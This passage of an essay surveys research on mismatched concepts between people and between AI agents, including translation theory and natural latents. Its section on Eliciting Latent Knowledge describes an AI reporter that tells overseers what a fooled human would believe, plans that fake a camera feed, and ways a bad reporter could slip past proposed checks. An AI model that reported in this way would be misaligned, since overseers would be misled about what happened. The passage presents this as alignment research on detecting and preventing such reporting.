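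With up to 100 people judging each word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. A larger sample would probably turn up more, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form, the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of versions found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of versions that only one person held, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two people held. Suppose 100 people held ten versions, four of them with a single holder and two with a pair of holders. The estimate would then be about 14. The more versions have a single holder, the likelier it is that the next person will bring a new one. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions. The chance that two random people shared a version was between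 14% and 70%, depending on the animal, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

A second experiment gave similar numbers using a different method. A thousand people said which of 105 adjectives applied to particular animals or politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They may have had different ideas of seals or of gracefulness, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

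The exact counts depend on how much inconsistency the method allows for and how many questions people answer. They also concern similarity and features rather than naming, so *p* for the word itself may be tiny. In that case, a mismatch over "penguin" stays hidden until someone reasons from what penguins are like.

People don't expect such differences either, so they have little reason to check whether they have been understood. The participants usually overestimated agreement, and their estimates rose only for questions on which more than about 80% of people really agreed.

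### Missing a break in the conversation

People might still discover a mismatch if they quickly noticed when a conversation stopped making sense. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested this in online chats. Pairs of students in separate rooms had 15 minutes to find the colour differences between their two copies of a cartoon of famous people, while another pair discussed a cartoon of different people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software swapped partners without telling anyone, so that messages about one cartoon reached people looking at the other. The researchers then told participants that half of them had received messages meant for someone else, and offered $3 for correctly saying which half they were in.

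Eight of 19 participants thought they had talked to the same partner throughout. In a second experiment, where pairs discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with, 5 of 15 thought so. The proportions fell to 33% and 27% when the researchers left out chats in which the swaps might have been hard to spot. Four people who later read transcripts recognized most of the swaps, misjudging only one of the 20 crossed chats from the first experiment and four of the 20 from the second. The researchers also described the situation to 20 other students and professors, who all expected people to notice.

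The experiments were small, and some participants may have been guessing. In chats without any swaps, 6 of 20 people still said they had received stray messages. If people who noticed nothing in the crossed chats made this mistake at the same rate, fewer than half of the participants really noticed the swaps.

Galantucci and Roberts suggest that hearers assume a remark is relevant and look for a reading that makes it relevant. People may also avoid questioning a remark because it can be awkward. Both habits would help hide a difference in concepts, which is usually harder to notice than a message about the wrong cartoon.

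### Success with opposite meanings

Researchers can inspect what an artificial agent means by a signal, but they have to infer what a person means. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of simple programs invent signals for a game. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the receiver, which then opens or closes a switch. Each light has one correct switch position, which neither agent knows at the start. Both receive the same reward, but the sender never sees the switch and the receiver never sees the light. The agents take both roles over many rounds and learn to repeat whatever earned a reward. Their separate surroundings represent very different ways of perceiving the world, such as a person's and a machine's.

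After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the full reward every time. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times. In about 40% of the runs the two agents had come to use the signals in the same way, and in another 40% they used them in exactly opposite ways. Suppose red needs the switch closed and green needs it open. A pair with these habits never fails:

| | Sees red | Sees green | Hears "ba" | Hears "du" |
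|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | sends "ba" | sends "du" | opens | closes |
| Agent B | sends "du" | sends "ba" | closes | opens |

When A sees red, it sends "ba" and B correctly closes the switch. But A would have opened the switch on hearing "ba". If A assumes that B understands "ba" as A does, it will wrongly conclude that red needs an open switch. B will draw the same false conclusion when it sees red and sends "du", and every reward will seem to confirm the mistake.

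This arrangement fails when a third agent, C, joins. C should close the switch when A sends "ba" but open it when B does, yet C can respond to each signal in only one way, whoever sends it. After a newcomer joined, the groups averaged a reward of only 0.80 out of 1, even with another 10,000 rounds of practice. Pairs that had agreed on meanings successfully added the newcomer, while pairs with opposite meanings did not.

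Groups of three agents nearly always developed shared meanings when all the members talked to each other from the start. By the end of their first 10,000 rounds, the receiver did what the sender would have done with the same signal 98% of the time. Because agent C responds to agents A and B in the same way, A and B have to send the same signals, and the same is true of every other pair. Groups of three or four still often ended up with misunderstandings when Kondylidis and colleagues kept some members apart, so a larger group was not enough by itself. In the restricted groups of three, the receiver matched the sender 50% of the time.

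This world had only two lights and two actions, though a version with three of each gave the same pattern. People usually see some of what their partners do, which would expose many such misunderstandings. Still, the result suggests an easy test for any pair that works well together: having one of them work with someone new.

### Agents that see the same pictures differently

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, instead gave two agents the same photographs but different ways of seeing them. Each agent had a fixed image network and started without any language. One agent proposed a caption of up to five made-up symbols, and the other compared it with its own caption for the photograph. If *v* is the listener's view of the photograph, *c* its own caption and *c*′ the proposed one, the listener adopted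 the proposal with probability

min(1, *p*(*v* | *c*′)/*p*(*v* | *c*)).

Here *p*(*v* | *c*) is the probability that the listener's model assigns to the listener's view of the photograph, given the caption. The listener always adopts a proposed caption that fits its view better than its own caption does, and adopts one that fits half as well with probability one half. The agents then learn from the captions they keep, without any reward for being understood.

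Ochiai and colleagues compared three pairs of networks. For each pair, they measured how much the two networks agreed about which photographs were alike, and how often one agent could use the other's caption to pick the right photograph from ten. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Networks | Correlation between their similarity patterns | Correct photograph chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 75.5% |
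| Larger and smaller versions of one type | 0.42 | 62.0% |
| Two different types | 0.07 | 35.5% |

The agents developed shared captions in every pairing, but the captions carried less information when the networks were less alike. The larger and smaller versions formed 39% fewer shared captions than the identical pair, though each caption covered a similarly narrow range of photographs. The two different types formed far fewer, and each covered a broad mix of objects. Those captions also matched one agent's way of grouping photographs more closely than the other's. The shared captions therefore distinguished photographs less finely than either agent could on its own.

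The listener's check kept the agents from settling on a few captions. When Ochiai and colleagues made the listener accept every proposal, the agents used only three or four different captions, compared with about 91 with the check. Their captions still resembled each other closely, but that was because they used so few. The study used one collection of photographs and three training runs for each pairing, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

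### Questions that expose a mismatch

People can find a mismatch before it causes a failure by asking for an example, though a typical example fits many concepts at once. If someone explains "furniture" by pointing to a chair, the listener still doesn't know whether bookends count. A contrast narrows the meaning more. Asking whether "soon" means today or this week usually settles more than asking for a definition, because the hearer can interpret the words of the definition differently too.

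Borderline cases can be especially useful for exposing a mismatch. Suppose a tenth of all cases are borderline, and two people disagree on 40% of those and on nothing else. They then disagree on 4% of cases overall. Five cases chosen at random have an 18% chance of exposing the difference, while five borderline cases have a 92% chance. Borderline cases are hard to find, though, because a case that seems clear to one person may be borderline for the other. Sometimes none are available, as when Greg learned "even" as "corner".

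Kent tried to fix meanings in advance. He and a colleague drew up a table in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. Some of his colleagues objected that many readers would still read such words loosely, whatever the writer intended, and Kent conceded the point. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

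Government surveys have the same problem with everyday words. Under the official US definition, a babysitter who works for several families has one job, but the babysitter might reasonably report several. In strictly standardised interviews, interviewers read each question aloud without explaining it, so that everyone hears the same words. Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, compared these interviews with ones in which the interviewer could explain the questions. About 40 people answered 12 questions about invented situations, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Some people saw a floor plan with a toilet and a sink in one room, which clearly counts. Others saw a room with only one fixture, which does not count under the official definition.

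| Accuracy of answers | Clear cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer could not explain | 97% | 28% |
| Interviewer could explain | 98% | 87% |

Anyone who looked only at the clear cases would have thought everybody understood the questions. In the complicated cases, people who could ask for help did so only 39% of the time, although the researchers had encouraged them to. Interviewers offered help unprompted in another 51%. The improvement therefore depended partly on interviewers suspecting a misunderstanding before the other person raised it. About 7% of the interviewers' explanations included some wrong information. The main drawback was that interviews took longer, typically 11.5 minutes instead of 3.4.

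Half the cases in that experiment were complicated by design, so it couldn't show how often such cases come up in real life. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore had interviewers ask 227 people about their own homes and purchases. Everyone answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. No one could get the questions explained in the first interview, but 109 people could in the second. Those people changed their answers more often than the others did, for reasons that fitted the official definitions better. The researchers had no records to check the answers against, but the changes suggest that a fair number of people had misunderstood a question the first time and answered anyway. The sponsoring agencies had already tested all ten questions, so better wording alone may not prevent such misunderstandings.

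Letting interviewers explain could also make people's answers depend on which interviewer they got. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, checked for this in a national face-to-face survey. Explanations again improved the answers, and the differences between interviewers did not grow substantially.

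### Alignment Games and repair with AI models

Survey interviewers have official definitions to work from. Someone who asks an AI model for a "clearer" paragraph or a "more engaging" design usually has none, and sees only the result, not how the model interpreted the request. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a framework for finding and repairing such mismatches. In its main example, someone asks for a science-camp poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person imagines bold shapes and less text, but the model produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the request.

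The framework lists seven places where two interpretations can diverge:

| Where they diverge | How it might happen with the poster |
|---|---|
| Attributes | One considers the amount of text and the other doesn't |
| Values | Both consider colour, but one wants it bright and the other muted |
| Relations | Only one thinks that larger type needs wider line spacing |
| Constraints | Only one requires the pictures to be scientifically accurate |
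| Goals | One aims for novelty and the other for easy reading |
| Importance | Both want it readable and playful, but rank these differently |
| Framing | One thinks of a birthday invitation and the other of a children's museum |

These differences can affect each other. Someone who thinks of a birthday invitation will probably also choose different pictures, colours and lettering, so correcting only the colours would leave most of the mismatch.

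Subramonyam and colleagues describe 34 "moves" for repair. Some change the available information, for example by explaining that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. Others change how the partner thinks about the task, perhaps by comparing the poster to a museum display. The most direct moves, such as ruling that readability matters more than novelty, change the interpretation itself. The 34 moves include giving examples, giving counterexamples and offering a choice between two versions.

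The best next step depends on how much the person already knows about the problem. Someone who only feels that the poster is "too childish" could ask for it to be less childish, but the model might then mute the colours and leave the crowded text alone. The person would do better to compare two versions that differ only in their pictures, then two that differ only in the amount of text. Once the person has found what makes the poster seem childish, a direct instruction is more likely to work. The repair can stop when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. This fits Kabbach and Herbelot's view that speakers need compatible concepts rather than identical ones, though a small difference over a safety requirement may matter more than a large one over taste.

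Alignment Games is a framework built from theory and examples, and its effectiveness is untested. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from research on human thinking, more than 200 hours of discussion, and problems that other researchers had reported with AI tools. They then used it to reinterpret the problems with three of those tools. One tool generated quiz questions from textbooks but was poor at identifying what to focus on. The researchers suggest that its criteria for what was "important" may have differed from the teachers', and sketch how a teacher could correct this. But they accept that this difference may not have caused the problem, and nobody tried the correction. They call for experiments on whether repair takes less effort with their approach than with ordinary prompting.

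The survey experiments give some reason to expect clarification to help, but they involved two people and an agreed definition. A word may affect an AI model's output in ways that neither its ordinary meaning nor the model's explanation would suggest. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore treat a model's account of its interpretation as a working tool, not a reliable report of its internal processing. If the model's explanation is that it took "appealing" to mean colourful, the person can correct that interpretation, but something else may have shaped the poster.

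## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Clarifying a word works only if one agent's concept can be expressed in the other's terms, which depends on how the two agents divide up the cases.

### How much a translation loses

Suppose the world has four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Alice has one word for states 1 and 2 and another for states 3 and 4. Bob has a word for state 1, a word for state 2, and a single word for states 3 and 4. Bob can express Alice's concepts exactly, because each of his words falls within one of hers. Alice can work out Bob's word from her own when the state is 3 or 4, but not when it is 1 or 2, because her word for those states covers two of his.

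Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob uses word *b* with probability *p*(*b*), the entropy of his word is

*H*(*B*) = −Σ *p*(*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*).

His three words have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, which gives 1.5 bits. The conditional entropy *H*(*B* | *A*) is the average uncertainty about Bob's word that remains once we know Alice's:

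*H*(*B* | *A*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *H*(*B* | *A* = *a*).

Half the time, Alice's word leaves two of Bob's words equally likely, and the other half it determines Bob's word. *H*(*B* | *A*) is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 0.5 bits, while *H*(*A* | *B*) is 0. An exact translation exists when the conditional entropy is zero.

Suppose instead that Bob has one word for states 1 and 3 and another for states 2 and 4. Whichever word Alice uses, Bob's two words remain equally likely. Both conditional entropies are 1 bit, so neither agent's word gives any information about the other's. The same would be true of the word "fruit" if a botanist and a cook talked equally often about apples, tomatoes, rhubarb and carrots. In a real kitchen, they would agree about most foods, so translation would lose much less information.

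The measure depends on how often each case comes up but not on how much it matters. If state 1 is an edible mushroom and state 2 is a poisonous one that looks like it, the half bit Alice is missing could lead her to eat the poisonous one and die.

To calculate these numbers, we need to know which word each agent would use in each state. Two people who don't share a language don't have this information, so each has to work out what the other's words mean from what the other does.

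### Quine and Davidson on the limits of translation

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that this kind of evidence can never single out one correct translation. He imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and she guesses that it means "rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" when other animals appear and noting whether people agree. But "undetached rabbit part" would pass all the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a piece of rabbit still attached to it. She could point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she would first have to work out which of their expressions means "the same as", and the one she picks might mean "part of the same rabbit as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy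 of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the fact is hard to discover.

Quine also made this argument about whole theories. Two theories can agree on every observation and differ elsewhere, so two linguists could match all of a speaker's sentences about visible things and still attribute different theories to the speaker. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence doesn't settle theories in physics either, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation remains unsettled even after we accept a physical theory. The theory fixes the facts about trees, but two linguists who accept it could still translate differently. In a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine describes rival translation manuals as "compatible with the totality of speech dispositions" but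 incompatible with each other. The argument also applies to one's own language. A passage in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017) points out that translating English into the foreign language with one manual and back with the other could produce strange English.

Most of the mismatches described so far differ from Quine's example because they show up in behaviour. A trichromat and a dichromat accept different lights as matching, which a linguist could observe, whereas "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply on exactly the same occasions. Quine's argument does not concern observable differences. He denies that there is any further fact about meaning once all the behaviour has been matched. He accepted that translation works in practice and that some manuals are better than others. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree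 and probably not very high.

Researchers can read a neural network's activations, which gives them evidence that Quine's linguist lacked. They can distinguish two networks that give the same answers using different algorithms, such as the "clock" and the "pizza". Quine might not have accepted that this evidence settles translation, since he thought that translation would stay open even given every physical fact. But he counted only behaviour as relevant to meaning, which is less obviously right for a network whose workings we can inspect.

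Quine's student Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes no sense to suppose some people have concepts so foreign that we couldn't translate any of their language. To credit such people with a conceptual scheme, we would have to suppose that what they say is largely true but untranslatable. Yet we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it. For example, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white. Davidson thought that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from such translation.

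Someone might try to show in steps that a language could be untranslatable for us. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us they were, we might start to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

Partial failures of translation are easier to understand. Suppose you see a ketch sail past and your companion calls it a yawl, which is a similar kind of sailing boat. Your companion may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word differently from you. You can conclude this only by assuming that they are right about most other things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson held that no principle can settle whether such a difference lies in beliefs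 or in concepts. This is a reason not to expect too much from the test of giving both people the same full information.

Davidson's argument therefore allows for the French words for chairs and the chess player's forks. He accepted that one language may have words with no counterpart in another, and thought we could make sense of these gaps because we can translate so much else. But he denied that we could ever be in a position to judge that someone's concepts are radically different from ours. This is a reason to be careful with claims that an AI model has "alien" concepts, because anyone who can describe such a concept has already connected it to something familiar. However, the argument is about speakers and the sentences they hold true, and a network's activations are not sentences that anyone asserts. A network could predict well using quantities that nobody has interpreted, and Davidson's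 argument doesn't show that each of them can be translated.

### Conditions that guarantee a translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when such an assurance is available. Its theorem concerns latent variables, the unobserved variables that an agent's model of the world uses to explain observations. For example, a doctor may attribute a patient's fever and cough to flu.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model that gives probabilities for two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ. The theorem makes three assumptions:

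- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂ the same probability.
- **An agreed split.** Both agents divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variable explains the whole connection between the parts. Once we know its value λ, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂, so *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = *P*(*x*₁ | λ) × *P*(*x*₂ | λ).

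Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever he has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure if hers also satisfies a fourth condition, redundancy. Redundancy means that one can work out the variable's value from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. They call a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

Suppose we have two photographs of the same bicycle, one from Monday and one from Tuesday. Each shows whether the bicycle is red or blue and whether the day was wet or dry, and the weather on the two days is unrelated. The colour is a natural latent because either photograph reveals it and, once we know it, Monday's photograph doesn't help us predict Tuesday's.

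Given the value of Bob's latent variable, the two photographs are independent, by mediation. But they always show the same colour. Two independent things can always match only if neither can vary, just as two separately rolled dice can match every time only if both always land on one particular number. Each value of Bob's latent variable must therefore fix the colour, so he can read the colour from it. Agreement on observables is necessary here because it ensures that Bob's model also gives zero probability to a red bicycle on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday.

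Now suppose Alice's latent variable is the colour together with Monday's weather. It still explains the whole connection between the photographs, but Tuesday's photograph doesn't reveal Monday's weather. Bob can use Tuesday's photograph as his latent variable, because once we know everything in it, Monday's photograph adds nothing to what we know about it. If wet and dry days are equally common, Bob lacks 1 bit of the information needed to work out Alice's variable.

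The same choice shows why redundancy is necessary. Bob may always use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, so if Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, each observable must determine her latent variable by itself, which is what redundancy means. Therefore, among latent variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents guarantee a translation. Other concepts may still be translatable for a particular partner. For example, if Bob also keeps track of Monday's weather, he can state Alice's larger concept.

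The guarantee holds in only one direction, as in the first four-state example. Bob can state Alice's concept, but he may have distinctions she lacks. If both have natural latents for the same two observables, each latent determines the other, so the concepts differ only in their labels.

### Gas temperature and coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. If two pieces of the gas are some distance apart and each contains a vast number of molecules, either piece gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one piece gives almost no information about the other. Another agent's theory of gases might have no word for temperature, but if it predicts the two pieces as well as ours does and explains their connection, we can calculate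 the temperature from the quantities it uses.

Real examples like this are only approximate, so the theorem also comes with a margin of error. If conditional entropy measures how far a concept falls short of redundancy, and the shortfall is at most *ε*ᵣ for each observable, then the other agent's latent variable determines the concept to within

*ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ

bits, where *ε*ₘ measures how far that latent variable falls short of perfect mediation. Small departures from the conditions therefore cause only small losses in translation.

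They work through the numbers for a biased coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because once she knows it, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually give the same one. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, mostly from coins with a bias close to ½, where the batches can easily disagree. By the formula, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation lowers this limit to 0.058.

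Someone who thinks in terms of bias can therefore express, with a small error, the concept of someone who only notices which side wins. The reverse isn't possible, because we would expect a majority of heads from a bias of either 0.6 or 0.9. The winning side is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the bias still connects the two batches after we know which side won. So a concept can be safe to translate without being a full natural latent, as long as it is redundant and the other agent's latent variable mediates.

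Whether a concept counts as a natural latent can depend on how we split the observables. We can learn little about whether a die is loaded from one roll, but a good deal from 500. The loading is therefore close to a natural latent if we split 1,000 rolls into two halves, but not if we treat every roll as a separate observable.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if each observable alone reveals some shared fact and the two are otherwise unrelated. The heights of fathers and sons are related, for example, but no fact that we could learn from either height alone explains the relationship.

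### Agents that observe or predict differently

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, and agents with different senses may not meet them. Suppose a trichromat has different names for two equally common lights that look the same to a deuteranope. The deuteranope then has one bit of uncertainty about which name the trichromat would use, and no change to the deuteranope's way of thinking can recover that bit from the light alone. The two could restrict themselves to things they both observe, such as how a tomato feels and tastes, because the theorem lets agents disagree about everything else. The deuteranope could also add a new observable by using an instrument that measures what the missing cones would have detected.

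Agents with different senses may also differ in what counts as an observation. A person infers from the steam that a kettle is hot, while a network that receives infrared images gets the heat directly as input. The person's latent variable is the network's observable, so applying the theorem requires a third description of the kettle that covers the other two. In the photograph experiment by Ochiai and colleagues, the least similar networks developed the least informative captions, which is consistent with this account, though the experiment didn't test the theorem.

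The theorem's requirement that both agents agree on predictions is a further obstacle for AI models. If a model can tell from a blood sample who will fall ill next year and doctors cannot, they disagree about the probabilities, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the quantities the model uses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases where the model predicts better than people do, which are where people most want a translation. The model and the doctors may still agree about many simpler observables, and a natural latent for those would be translatable. Wentworth and Lorell see the similarities between separately trained networks as evidence that concepts often converge.

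Mediation is also a demanding condition for a human concept to meet. "Flu" explains part of the connection between a fever and a cough, but other infections explain part of it too. A doctor's full set of concepts may come closer to mediating than any single concept does.

Finally, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. The agents still have to find out which words stand for which natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Someone could be certain that a network's activations determine the temperature without knowing how to calculate it from them.

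### A translator that predicts what people would believe

An obvious way to find the translation is to train a translator on questions people can already answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how this could produce the wrong translator even if a correct one exists.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, is given a camera's current view and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the plan is carried out. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to understand, and some produce a good video without protecting the diamond, for example by letting a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent this trick somehow, or it couldn't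 have predicted the video.

Suppose people add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. If *z* is the predictor's internal state, the reporter that they want computes

*c*(*z*),

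where *c* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues call this a direct translator. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, for instance, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of these descriptions covers it.

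But training could instead produce a reporter that computes

*h*(*v*(*z*)),

where *v*(*z*) is the predicted video and *h* is what a person would conclude from watching it. This is a human simulator. The two reporters differ only when the video would mislead a person:

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
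| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a picture of it | No | Yes |

The training examples contain only cases like the first two, because people would label the third one wrongly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score. If some cases like the third are included with the wrong label, the simulator scores higher, since it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels.

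A direct translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor works with atoms, the translator needs a long series of steps to get from atoms to molecules, from molecules to solid objects, and from objects to the number of people in a room. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. With enough steps, the translator could therefore become more complicated than the simulator. If training favours the simpler of two reporters that fit the examples equally well, it will then produce the simulator.

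Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. One person proposes a method, another describes a situation in which it might fail, and one plausible failure is enough to reject it. Their argument so far shows that training on human answers could go wrong, but not how often it would. They don't expect the clean gap between atoms and objects to be typical, and worry more about networks whose internal quantities don't resemble any concept a person would recognise. In 2021, they were unsure whether matching the two sets of concepts made up 5% or 50% of the remaining problem.

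### Attempts to avoid the human simulator

Someone who secretly sabotages the camera can supply better labels, because they know what really happened even though an observer would be fooled. A reporter that imitates the observer gets these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate a more careful observer who checks for every known trick. It would then fail only when the trick depends on something nobody understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors. AI assistants might teach people such facts so that they could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues answer that explaining what the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training it did.

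Another approach is to penalise the simulator for how it works. The predictor calculates the video last, after it has calculated what happens in the room, so a reporter that relies on the video needs the final stage of the calculation. One could therefore reward reporters for using only the early stages. This might fail if, for example, a thief first fakes the camera picture and then steals the diamond only if no one will notice. Once the camera is faked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still steal it. A reporter rewarded for answering early could then say "safe" based only on what people will believe.

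In the following January and February, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One proposal, by Sam Marks, would require the reporter to give similar answers in similar situations. Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays "stolen".

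The Center replied that similar situations may not have similar internal states. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change to the state but a large change in what it represents. The Center had replies to other proposals too:

| Proposal | How a bad reporter might get around it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | It hides useful information in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check |
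| Limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter reads | Fewer activations may be enough to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The best compression may itself involve predicting what people will believe |

Some of these replies need further assumptions. For example, the Center doubted whether the bad kind of compression would always be practical to compute. It awarded prizes to proposals that avoided the failures it had already listed, even if it could describe a new failure.

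### Many dictionaries for the same answers

A reporter that contains no model of a person could still go wrong. It needs a kind of dictionary that links each human word to something in the predictor, and many dictionaries can make all the training answers true. Suppose the predictor represents a million yes-or-no facts that have nothing to do with the diamond, each true half the time. On average, about one of them will match the right answers to 20 questions by chance. With 40 questions, the chance that any of them matches falls to about one in a million. But a dictionary can also combine facts, so that "the diamond is there" means that one fact is true or another is false. Ruling out these combinations takes more questions because there are far more of them than single facts. The signalling agents that Kondylidis and colleagues trained in 2025 had the same problem on a small scale, because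 their rewards fitted two opposite interpretations of the signals.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a much more general version of this objection. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he argued that even if we settle which of our sentences are true, we can change what the words refer to and keep every sentence true. He thought adding a rule about what words refer to wouldn't help, because the rule is also made of words that need interpreting. David Lewis replied that some interpretations are better than others because they pick out more natural properties. For example, "green" could mean "green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards", which fits everything anyone has said so far. On Lewis's view it means green, because green things really are alike in a way that things fitting the other definition are not.

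For AI models, penalising complicated dictionaries is roughly equivalent to Lewis's reply, and it would probably remove most of the accidental matches. It might not remove the human simulator's reading, in which "the diamond is there" means that a person watching the video would think it is there. That reading may be fairly simple in the predictor's terms, and more training answers of the same kind won't rule it out either.

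Evidence from inside the predictor could help more. If a quantity inside it really represents the diamond's position, changing that quantity should change its predictions about the pedestal, the alarm and the thief's bag. Abram Demski won one of the Center's prizes for a proposal based on this idea. His method changes the predictor's state just enough to change the reporter's answer, recalculates everything that depends on the change, and then questions the reporter further. Other researchers have since trained models to describe activations directly.

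Even a correct translation can leave out something important. European mineralogists did not know until 1863 that "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a predictor in 1763 had distinguished them and predicted that a thief would swap a piece of jadeite for one of nephrite. If the owner asked whether the jade would still be in the vault, a direct translator would correctly answer yes. Like Alice with the two mushrooms, the owner could not ask about a difference that might matter a great deal. A better reporter could warn that the answer depends on a distinction the owner lacks, but the owner would have to learn the distinction to know whether to worry.

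## How far learned models share human concepts

If AI models already sort the world much as people do, people will need to learn fewer new distinctions to understand them. One view is that models trained on the same world converge on similar concepts, including human ones, as they improve. Another is that model concepts will grow further from human ones once models can do things people can't.

### The case for convergence

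Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" are like two shadows of one event, and a network that predicts either images or text well must capture something about dogs and beaches.

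There are several reasons to expect different networks to learn similar features. A network that only separates cats from dogs could rely on ears, fur or many other features, but one that must also identify breeds and find paws has fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

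Huh and colleagues show mathematically that convergence would happen in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description. Their model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often the two occur together. If gulls and beaches occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the ratio is 8 for pictures and for descriptions alike. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same similarities. Real pictures and words don't match one to one. No photograph fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and Huh and colleagues accept that models can agree only as far as their inputs share information.

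People and models learn from the same world, and language models also learn from what people write, so they may share some concepts. The theorem about natural latents also suggests that some concepts, such as temperature, can be translated between many agents. However, Huh and colleagues warn that models may resemble people partly because developers try to build human-like systems.

### The case for a widening gap

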